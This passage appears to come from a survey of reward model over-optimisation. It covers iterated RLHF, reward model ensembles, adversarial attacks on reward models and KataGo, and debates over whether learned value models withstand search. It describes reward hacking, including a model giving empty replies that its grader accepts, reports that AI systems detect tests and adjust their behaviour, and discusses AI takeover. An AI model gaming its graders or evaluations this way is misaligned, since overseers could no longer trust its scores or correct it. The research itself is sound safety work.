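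The more direct repair is to collect labels for the outputs that the search produced, retrain the reward model on them, and search again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a language model against a reward model.)

A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million. In each round, the language model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better one, and the team trained a new proxy on these choices. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score higher on the proxy, for 6,000 steps and with a very small KL penalty.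 They ran nearly every version eight times with different random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, falling below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, provided the language model restarted from its original weights each round. The proxy's scores also came closer to the gold scores from round to round.

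Keeping all the old labels worked best. With this method, the fourth-round proxy learned from four times as many comparisons as the first-round proxy, and its advantage was clearest at divergences between 50 and 200. Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons worked less well, as did training on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds.

Part of this advantage comes from having more data, which Gao and colleagues had already found to reduce over-optimisation. But a proxy trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round proxy, which was trained on the same number, so it also matters which responses are labelled. A control with 4,000 labels collected before any search would show how much each factor contributes.

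The gains shrank after the third round, and every version still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth. In each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the language model's responses differed enough from those in the proxy's training data. New labels extend the region in which the proxy is reliable, but a strong enough search can still find responses outside it.

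Training against a better proxy did not reliably fix a language model that had already learned to exploit an earlier proxy. When each round continued from the previous round's language model, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable method, although it discards real improvements along with the exploits.

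The gold model's choices were correct by definition, but people who label a search's outputs may miss the fault that gave an output its high score. Their labels would then train the next proxy to make the same error.

### Averaging judges or taking the lowest score

Several reward models can score the same response, and their scores can then serve as a single reward. To see what this achieves, write the score from model $i$ as

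$$r_i = r^* + b + e_i$$

where $r^*$ is the true quality, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_i$ is an error peculiar to model $i$. Averaging five models reduces the typical size of the independent part to 45% of what it was, but leaves $b$ unchanged. The limit is the same as for many views of one object, where extra views stop helping once only shared faults remain.

Taking the lowest score is more cautious than averaging. If one model in five overrates a response by 10 points, the average rises by 2 points, while the lowest score doesn't rise. But if one model wrongly gives a good response a low score, that score alone can get the response rejected. If all five models overrate a response by 10 points, both the average and the lowest score rise by the full 10 points.

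Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared these two methods with a third, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R=\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)-\lambda\,\text{variance}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, which a gold model had labelled. The models differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and in the order of the data. In half the experiments, they also reversed 25% of the labels to roughly match how often human annotators disagree.

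With best-of-n sampling on up to 12,500 responses, all three methods improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement did not. Under reinforcement learning, these last two methods reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the remaining over-optimisation without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced its performance.

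Reward models that start from the same pretrained language model may share many errors. To measure this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 per size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they disagreed on responses selected by a search guided by one reward model. They disagreed more if they came from different pretrained models. Reward models from the same pretrained model as the one guiding the search still scored the selected responses too highly.

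Panels of judges with different origins therefore worked better. On summaries of Reddit posts, the team drew up to 64 candidates from a language model, chose the one with the highest average score, and compared it with an ordinary output. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary above the ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single judge, 87.3% with five judges of common origin, and 90% with five of different origins.

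Even the mixed panels failed when all their members gave high scores to the same feature. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in a helpful assistant's training data, but about half of its answers after reinforcement learning against a panel. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all score such outputs highly because they extrapolate in the same direction from similar data.

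The evidence that using several reward models helps is stronger than the evidence that it prevents over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found that taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives, though the differences were small. They also found that their main evaluator, a larger reward model trained on the same data, missed some over-optimisation that a separate language model detected. In the four-round experiment, Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the proxies from all rounds was no better than using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter proxies, however, taking either the average or the lowest score came close to matching the results of keeping all the labels.

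*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for averages. As the average includes more unbiased reward models, the trained language model approaches the one that the true reward would produce. If the reward models share a bias, it instead approaches the language model that is best under the biased average.

### Training on disagreement

Disagreement between judges can also guide a search for exploits. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack one reward model, $R_1$, with the help of another, $R_2$. The attacker's task was to maximise

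$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\quad\text{while keeping}\quad R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the prompt, and $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. The large weight on $R_2$ matters. With equal weights, the attacker can produce responses that both models like but one likes more, and the success rate in a test with a gold model fell from 93% to 16%.

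The team attacked three leading reward models of the time. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the attacker's response to an ordinary one but an evaluator preferred the ordinary one. The human evaluators judged 50 responses for each method.

| Reward model | Success according to people | Success according to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% |
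| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 82% |

The exploits differed between models. Skywork gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language models used as evaluators can be fooled too, which may explain the 24%.

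Researchers repaired a reward model by pairing about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with ordinary ones, labelling the ordinary response as better each time, and retraining the model from scratch. The attack succeeded so often that no person had to check the labels. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, but their peak quality was only slightly higher. The whole process used 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

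Improvement over a longer training run is good evidence that the repair helped, because the team used a different search to find the exploits. The attack's failure after two rounds is weaker evidence, since the team retested with the same kind of attack. Their method also can't find a response that both reward models overrate. Adding more than about 1,000 of the attacker's responses made the results worse, possibly because the responses were too similar to one another.

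Their measurements are also evidence against penalising disagreement on every output. The disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's responses (−0.70). Unusually large disagreement is therefore a good sign of an exploit, but penalising ordinary disagreement mostly adds noise.

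### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a useful test of repeated retraining because the target, winning the game, can be measured exactly. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source program when the experiments began, uses a neural network to estimate who is winning and then searches possible continuations. An attacker can win by steering the game into positions where the network's estimate is wrong.

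*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it before KataGo detects the danger. KataGo's developer began including such positions in training, and the original attacker gradually stopped winning. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), the attacker won 47% of its games against the retrained program.

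*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the developer's continued training on positions from known attacks. For the second, the team alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced the usual kind of network with a vision transformer. Their attackers could run the program's network on any position but could not see its weights. The table shows how often new attackers won, and the total compute used to train them as a share of the compute used to train the program.

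| Program | Positions searched per move | Attack | Attacker's wins | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Separately trained ring attack | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ninth attacker | 59% | 26% |
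| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth attacker | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

Defending KataGo against known attacks was easy. Between December 2023 and May 2024, its developer added positions from the two new attacks to its training. The win rate fell from 65% to 3% for the ring attack and from 91% to zero for the gift attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older ring attacker to the May program in 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the program. The adapted attacker used a larger ring and won most of its games.

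People can hardly tell the different ring attacks apart, and someone who knows how to beat one can almost certainly beat them all. The program did not learn the general rule from its examples. Deeper search did not make up for this, since the original KataGo still lost 72% of games to the first attacker even when it searched ten million positions per move.

The nine rounds of retraining also weakened the program in ordinary play, and it lost 66% of its games against the KataGo version it started from. The vision transformer had learned only from its own games, yet it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. The high relative cost listed for the transformer in the table partly reflects how little training it had received. Since both kinds of network have the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause.

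### Does the exploitable region shrink or move?

Let $E_n$ be the exploitable region after round $n$. Retraining shrinks the region if $E_{n+1}$ is a smaller set inside $E_n$. It moves the region if $E_{n+1}$ also contains inputs that the earlier judge scored correctly. A single round can remove some exploitable inputs and add others.

Old exploits stop working in both cases, so retesting them doesn't distinguish the two. They may stop working even if the judge learns nothing new, because some exploits, like Nakkiran's, rarely fool a freshly trained network. A team that retrains a judge from scratch therefore needs a control judge trained on the old labels with a new random seed. Only exploits that fool the control but not the judge trained on the new labels show that those labels helped.

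A more informative test is to try each new exploit on the older judges. If it works on them too, the weakness was already there and retraining missed it. If it fails, retraining may have created the weakness. In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues found that an attacker able to beat one version could also beat the earlier ones. This suggests that the region was shrinking and each new attacker found another part of the original weakness.

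The gift attack is harder to classify, because it worked much better against the December 2023 program than against other versions, which could mean that retraining created the weakness. But the weakness was probably older, since KataGo's developer found that earlier versions also misjudged the positions that the attack produces. The attacker had probably learned to lead only the December 2023 version into those positions.

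Even if the region shrinks, its size is a poor guide to safety, because very rare errors can still lie close to ordinary inputs. The work needed to find an exploit matters more. Tseng and colleagues measure a program's robustness by the least computing needed to train an attacker that beats it a given share of the time. Any successful attack sets an upper limit on this amount, but a failed one doesn't set a lower limit. The first ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

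Each judge must also be tested against new attackers, with settings chosen for that judge. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 versions of one attack, which differed only in their settings. The best settings against one defence were mostly not the best against another. Reusing attackers from an earlier round would therefore make the latest judge look safer than it is.

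By this measure, the nine rounds in Go helped only when the program searched deeply. When it searched 256 positions per move, a new attacker needed about 500 GPU-days to win more than 60% of games, less than the first attacker had needed against the original KataGo. When it searched 4,096 positions, two new attackers won only 4% and 5% of games. The ninth attacker, which built on the training of the previous eight, still won 59%.

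Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and learning to resist them took 282. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggests that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might eventually take too much compute to be practical. Because finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, the quickest way to test this would be to find more varied attacks with less compute.

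## Must a learned value model withstand search?

In debates about AI safety, a learned value model is a model trained on human judgements to score how good plans or outcomes are. It is a reward model with a much larger task. An AI system that chose its actions by these scores might exploit errors in them, as chatbots in training exploit the errors of reward models. Researchers disagree about whether this would happen and how much harm it would do, and they have argued partly about pictures of faces.

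### Faces and fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile because leaving out one part of it could ruin the result. For example, an AI that understood everything people value except their dislike of boredom might find the best experience and repeat it forever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered by comparing human values to faces. Faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. But programs that learn from photographs can generate convincing faces with every essential feature, although nobody could write down a full description of a face. A model that learned human values from examples might also come close enough.

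Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, was not persuaded. He replied that the test is whether the image a model scores as most facelike looks human.

Grace was describing samples from a generator, while Soares was asking about a search for the highest score. Searches against ordinary classifiers mostly produce noise or abstract patterns, but searches against robustly trained ones can produce recognisable objects, especially from a good starting image.

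For face generators, it isn't even clear what "maximally facelike" means. The ones Grace pointed to are generative adversarial networks, which consist of two networks trained together. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator tries to tell generated images from real photographs. If $p_{\text{real}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ are the probability densities of an image $x$ among real photographs and generated images, the best possible discriminator gives it the score

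$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

The discriminator gives a score of 2/3 to an image that is twice as common among real photographs as among generated ones, however good a face it shows. The top score goes to an image that occurs among real photographs but that the generator never produces, perhaps because of an unusual earring. For images that come from neither source, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and training doesn't control the score. A search for the image the discriminator scores highest may find something horrifying, as several people in the dispute predicted, but that would not show that the generator had failed to learn what faces look like.

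Another candidate is the image the generator makes when its random inputs are all zero, where their density is highest. In StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator, this is a normal face. However, the input with the highest density need not produce the image with the highest density, because the generator can spread some images out and squeeze others together. Neither density measures how good a face is.

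### The argument in five premises

Whether Soares's question matters for AI safety depends on how a powerful AI system would choose what to do. The argument that its value model must withstand search has five premises:

1. The value model agrees with people about ordinary cases.
2. A capable agent chooses plans by searching for a high score from the value model.
3. A strong search finds plans that score highly but are not good.
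4. People notice the problem too late, or see too little of it, to correct it.
5. The resulting outcomes are bad.

Experiments with classifiers, reward models and Go programs provide direct evidence about the premises on ordinary agreement and strong search, although the tasks are much narrower than judging the future of the world. The evidence about how agents choose plans and how well people can correct them is partial. The claim that the outcomes would be bad rests mostly on analogies and mathematical models.

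Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who reject the case for doom, complain that there is no clear argument to answer, because no single text unites the people who make the case. They treat Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the closest thing to such a text, but object that it lacks the evidence its title calls for. On the other side, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

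### Agreement about ordinary cases

Grace's analogy supports the premise that a value model can agree with people about ordinary cases, but values are harder to learn from examples than faces. Every photograph of a person shows a real face, so the training data contain no mistakes about what a face is. There is no comparable collection of plans known to have turned out well, and human annotators often disagree even about which of two chatbot answers is better.

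A model can also learn a target that is close to, but different from, the one its users want. DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players, only for winning. A half-point win counts as much as a fifty-point win, so the program often gives points away when it is far ahead. This makes it a poor adviser for a player who wants to know the best move, although it does what its training rewarded.

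These objections don't help the case for the value model. If it disagrees with people about ordinary plans, an agent that uses it may choose badly even without a strong search. The premise is a concession to optimists, and the argument is about what could still go wrong if they are right.

A related reply to Grace is that nobody should have expected a very capable AI to misunderstand human values, because it would learn about them as it learns about engineering or chemistry. On this view, the danger is that it would understand them and pursue something else. Some participants in the early debates remember this as the original worry, while others remember real doubt about whether an AI could learn human values at all. Either way, a system's knowledge of human values does not help if the scores that select its plans don't use it.

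### Sampling plans or maximising over them

A more serious objection is that capable agents need not search for high scores. The best image generators sample, producing images about as often as similar ones occur in the training data, rather than looking for the image with the highest score. An AI could likewise sample a realistic plan for reaching a goal. Its plans would then rarely be the strange ones that a value model scores too highly.

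But a system that samples from the plans people usually make will usually achieve what people achieve. That is of little use to someone who wants, for example, an exceptionally good essay, and much of the interest in advanced AI comes from the hope that it will do better.

One could instead sample only from the good plans. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a plan among realistic plans and $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ is the value model's estimate that it is good, a planner can sample from

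$$p_w(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)^w$$

With $w=0$, the planner ignores the value model and produces typical plans. With $w=1$, if the value model is accurate, Bayes' rule implies that the planner samples from the distribution of realistic plans that are good. As $w$ grows, the planner moves from sampling towards choosing the plan with the highest estimate.

Even at $w=1$, the value model's rare errors matter if plans that meet the planner's standard are rare. Suppose the model accepts every plan that meets the standard but also wrongly accepts one realistic plan in a million. The table shows what share of the accepted plans would be errors.

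| Plans that really meet the standard | Share of accepted plans that are errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

The value model is equally accurate on ordinary plans in every row. Sampling protects a planner with a modest target, but if the target is a one-in-100-million success, the planner will almost always get a failure that looks like a success, even if no part of the system maximises anything.

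Reinforcement learning already searches for high-scoring outputs, but this doesn't show that the trained model itself will search for high scores when it plans.

### Wanting diamonds or wanting high marks

The AI researcher Alex Turner objected in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) to a common design for AI agents, in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, so they train the actor to find plans that the grader predicts will produce many diamonds. If training succeeds, the actor aims for high grades, and a plan that tricks the grader serves that aim as well as one that makes diamonds. The actor is then looking for the grader's errors, even though the designers wanted diamonds.

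Turner imagines two children whose mothers want them to work hard. One cares only about whether his mother would judge that he is working hard, so he gains from any way of deceiving her. The other cares about working hard, and he uses judgements about his plans to get his work done. For example, he notices that he will daydream in class if he keeps talking to his friends about video games. He has no reason to look for a plan that would fool his own judgement, because such a plan would not get any work done.

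An agent that chooses between 10 actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible plans. If one plan in a billion gets a high grade it doesn't deserve, there are 100 billion such plans, and an agent that searches every plan for the highest grade will probably choose one of them. An agent that thinks of five sensible plans and picks the best is very unlikely to come across one. Turner therefore objects to making a high grade the agent's goal and searching every possible plan for it, but not to planning or to grading a few plans along the way.

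He thought it about 95% likely that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% likely even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor. He accepts that strong search finds errors, but denies that a capable agent has to search in this way.

The two children also illustrate how an agent's goals can differ from the reward used to train it. Rewarding an agent whenever it touches a diamond strengthens whatever thinking led it to the diamond, which might include an interest in diamonds. It does not necessarily make the agent want rewards.

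One difficulty with Turner's proposal is that the child who values hard work can still make mistakes. He might read that brain surgery could cure distraction, overestimate the benefit and ask a friend to operate. Turner agrees that such agents can badly overrate a plan, but points out that they don't try to do so. They are still at risk if someone else designs the plans they see, or if one part of the agent misrepresents a plan to another.

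A deeper difficulty is that somebody has to give the child his values. In both stories the mother is the source of information about what is good, and an error in passing it on could leave the child with a slightly different goal, which he would pursue with all his intelligence. Turner accepts that an agent of this kind with bad values would be deadly. If the designers teach values by reinforcement learning, the training process also searches for high scores and rewards the agent for exploiting any scoring error it comes across. In the experiment with competition mathematics, for example, a small model learned to give the same empty reply to every problem because its grader found no mistake in it, and the model did not need to want high marks for this to happen.

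Some tasks may also require searching for a high score. A system can imitate people only where people already know what to do, and it can learn by trial and error only where it can make many attempts. For a new task with one attempt, it has to predict the results of different plans and choose one by some learned standard. Turner would reply that the agent should choose by its own values and search selectively. It is an open question how far such an agent could search before its own errors mattered.

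### Keeping the search near realistic plans

The premise that strong search finds errors has the most experimental support. Gilmer and colleagues produced an especially clear case with an artificial task called Adversarial Spheres. They trained a network to say whether a point in many dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3. The network in effect measured the point along a set of perpendicular axes and answered "larger" if

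$$\sum_i a_i x_i^2 > 1$$

where the numbers $a_i$ came from training. The network would be perfect if every $a_i$ lay between 0.59 and 1. After a million examples, it made no mistakes on ten million random points, although most of the $a_i$ were outside this range.

A random point spreads its length over all the axes, so only the average of the $a_i$ matters, and the errors cancel. A search can choose a point along a single axis whose $a_i$ is bad, and the network then gets it wrong. This point is on the sphere like any other, so it isn't unusual in the way that a picture of noise is. A network can therefore be right on nearly all ordinary cases even if most of what it has learned contains errors.

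Over-optimisation happens even when no opponent is trying to cause an error, so an AI that sincerely pursues an imperfect idea of the good may still be unsafe.

A better defence is to combine the value model with a generative model of realistic plans, so that the search penalises strange ones. A moderate $w$ in the formula above does this, and so does a KL penalty. Image generators steered by a classifier work this way and produce good pictures. In diffusion-based planners, a larger weight on the score gives plans that score higher but are less realistic.

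If the quality of realistic plans follows a normal distribution, the square-root limit that Aouad and colleagues derived for reward models gives an estimate of how much this protection restricts improvement. Raising the average quality by one standard deviation needs a KL divergence of 0.5, but raising it by five needs 12.5. A limit loose enough to allow the larger improvement also allows an error that originally affected one plan in 100,000 to appear in every plan, since that takes a divergence of only 11.5.

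A model of the past might also rate many good futures as unrealistic. One participant in the face dispute predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces, even with a face classifier to guide it. A planner that has to stay close to what people have done before might have similar trouble finding a cure for a disease that nobody has cured.

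Those who favour generative planners reply that people can plan things that have never happened, and that an AI could keep learning from the results of its own plans. The range of plans it treats as realistic would then expand step by step. The value model would have to improve at the same pace, because a wider range of plans gives the search more chances to find its errors. Collecting new labels after each round of search improved small reward models but did not stop over-optimisation.

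### Errors that people can see and afford

The analogy with faces is weakest when it comes to correcting mistakes. People almost always recognise a bad picture of a face, and a picture that looks like a face to everyone is good enough for most purposes. People are much worse at judging plans, because a plan's value depends on its consequences as well as on what people want. A change that takes one sentence to describe can have effects throughout the economy, so a plan can look good to everyone and still be bad.

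Training on human approval can make this worse, because predicting what people will approve of may be easier for an AI than working out what is good. For example, in the automated vault described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a plan could score well by making the cameras show a diamond that was no longer there.

Giving low scores to any outcome that people are unsure or disagree about might help a value model withstand search. This would exclude many strange plans, but not plans that people are confidently wrong about, and a search for high scores would favour those.

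Errors in generated faces also do little harm. If a generator produces one badly deformed face in a million, someone deletes the picture and perhaps adds it to the next round of training. A high-stakes decision may not allow this, because the first serious error could do irreparable damage. An average error rate is a poor measure of risk in such cases because it leaves out how much harm each error does. An error rate of one in a hundred causes an average of 0.01 units of harm per decision if each error does one unit of harm, while a rate of one in a million causes 1,000 units per decision if each error does a billion. Even at the lower rate, a system has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a million decisions.

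A system that fails once in a million decisions is still much better than one that steadily works towards a bad outcome. If learned value models give us the first kind of system instead of the second, Grace's argument rules out much of the danger, even if the remaining errors are serious. But an error rate measured on ordinary plans does not carry over to plans chosen by search. In the table above, the same one-in-a-million error rate went with anything from almost no failures to 99% failures, depending on how high a score the planner required.

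Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, raised these problems in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He also said that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

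If unsafe systems learn to recognise a test and always pass it, passing it is not evidence of safety, just as the vault's recordings were not evidence that the diamond was still there.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution. On this view, whether people can correct errors in time depends on how capable the systems have become.

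In its extreme form, "too late" means that nobody can stop the system any more. Christiano said he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The experiments on reward models don't test this forecast. They show that systems learn to exploit their graders, but a chatbot that does this can still be retrained.

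### How much a near miss loses

The last premise is that the outcomes would be bad. A slightly wrong value model might instead produce a world only slightly worse than the best possible one, and so still excellent. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines when this hope fails, starting from a mathematical model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. It describes the world by a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and resources are too limited to have as much as one likes of every feature. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them.

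In this model, maximising the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible value. If any beauty remained, the optimiser could raise the proxy by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources for more happiness.

In Neth's main example, true utility is happiness $x$ plus beauty $y$, neither can fall below zero, and resources allow any combination with

$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

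Each further unit of either feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The proxy measures only happiness. The table shows one possible route, starting with 3 units of each feature.

| State | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used for happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
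| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Best possible state, for comparison | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

True utility rises and then falls, as in the experiments on over-optimisation. Neth distinguishes two ways of measuring the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the gap in true utility between the best possible state and the final one, here 2.40, or 36% of the best utility. Actual proxy loss is the drop in true utility from the starting state to the final one, here 1.75. Optimising a proxy can produce an ideal loss without an actual loss. If the world had started with 2 units of each feature, maximising happiness would have raised true utility from 4 to 4.25, which is still far below the best possible.

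Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness to explain when a proxy does harm. Roughly, it holds if moving far enough in any direction must either exhaust the available resources or push utility below any given level. Maximising the proxy can then make true utility as low as you like, provided some neglected feature can fall far enough. In the example, if beauty could fall to −10, the final utility would be about −5.7.

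Neth objects that this shows only what would happen if features could fall that far. In the example they stop at zero, which saves a world that starts with 2 units of each. Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can still do harm in such a world.

He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one feature that the proxy omits. Maximising the proxy then never reaches a best possible state. Actual Balance holds if the present world has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every achievable world with the minimum of that feature is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leads to a worse world than doing nothing. The example satisfies Actual Balance when it starts with 3 units of each feature, but not when it starts with 2.

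Actual Balance is plausible for a proxy that ignores something important, such as freedom or health. But Neth's results concern the final state and don't show how soon harm begins. The model also assumes that the optimiser causes every change in the world, and Neth notes that the worst outcome might be prevented if the optimiser lacks such control. He suggests stopping as soon as things get worse, but this requires people to notice the decline, which may come late or have other causes. It also requires an AI system that lets people switch it off.

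Grace's analogy suggests that a learned value model would take every important feature into account, and the theorem does not directly apply to such a model. Suppose the proxy in Neth's example includes beauty but gives it too little weight.

| Weight given to beauty (correct weight is 1) | True utility at the proxy's maximum | Loss compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.64 | less than 0.1% |
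| 0.5 | 6.47 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 5.05 | 24% |
| 0 | 4.25 | 36% |

Halving the weight on beauty loses very little value, because each extra unit of happiness takes so many resources that the optimiser still produces a lot of beauty. With errors of this kind, values that are nearly right lead to an outcome that is nearly right. Turner makes a similar point about two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink ones and the other white. If both became superintelligent, both would make diamonds. But an AI whose only goal was a high grade from a judge of diamonds might make none.

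Most of the errors that searches have found in learned models are more than mild errors of weighting. The reward model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers was nearly right on ordinary text, but a search that relied on it lost nearly everything of value. How much value would be lost by searching with a learned value model therefore depends less on the model's average error than on whether the search can reach the inputs where its error is largest.
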